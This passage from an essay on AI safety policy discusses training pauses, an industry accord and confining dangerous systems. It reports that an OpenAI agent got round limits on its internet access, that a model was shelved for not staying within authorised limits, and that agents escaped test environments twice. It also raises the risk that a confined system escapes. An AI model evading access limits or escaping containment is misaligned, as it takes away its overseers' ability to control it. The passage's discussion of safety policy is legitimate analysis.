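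OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the pause covered evaluation and tool use by its most capable models as well as other training. Such a broad pause is a sensible way to contain a dangerous agent, but it also stops much of the safety research that needs those models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

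A few weeks can be enough to repair a leaky test environment, but the shortest stage in the hidden-goals programme takes a year, so these pauses couldn't have shown whether a longer pause would produce results of that kind. They do show that a leading company will stop for a few weeks after a serious incident. Nobody has tested whether its competitors would wait for a year.

In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Auditors may find reasons to delay a particular model, but none of this gives a research programme an extra year that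 it can plan on.

People who want more time for safety research could ask for a delay in deployment instead of a halt to all training. Under Bostrom's plan, a developer would keep the new system confined and let safety researchers study it before anyone else uses it. Work on larger models could continue. The most dangerous system in existence would also be running inside a laboratory, and it might escape, as OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments twice in three months.
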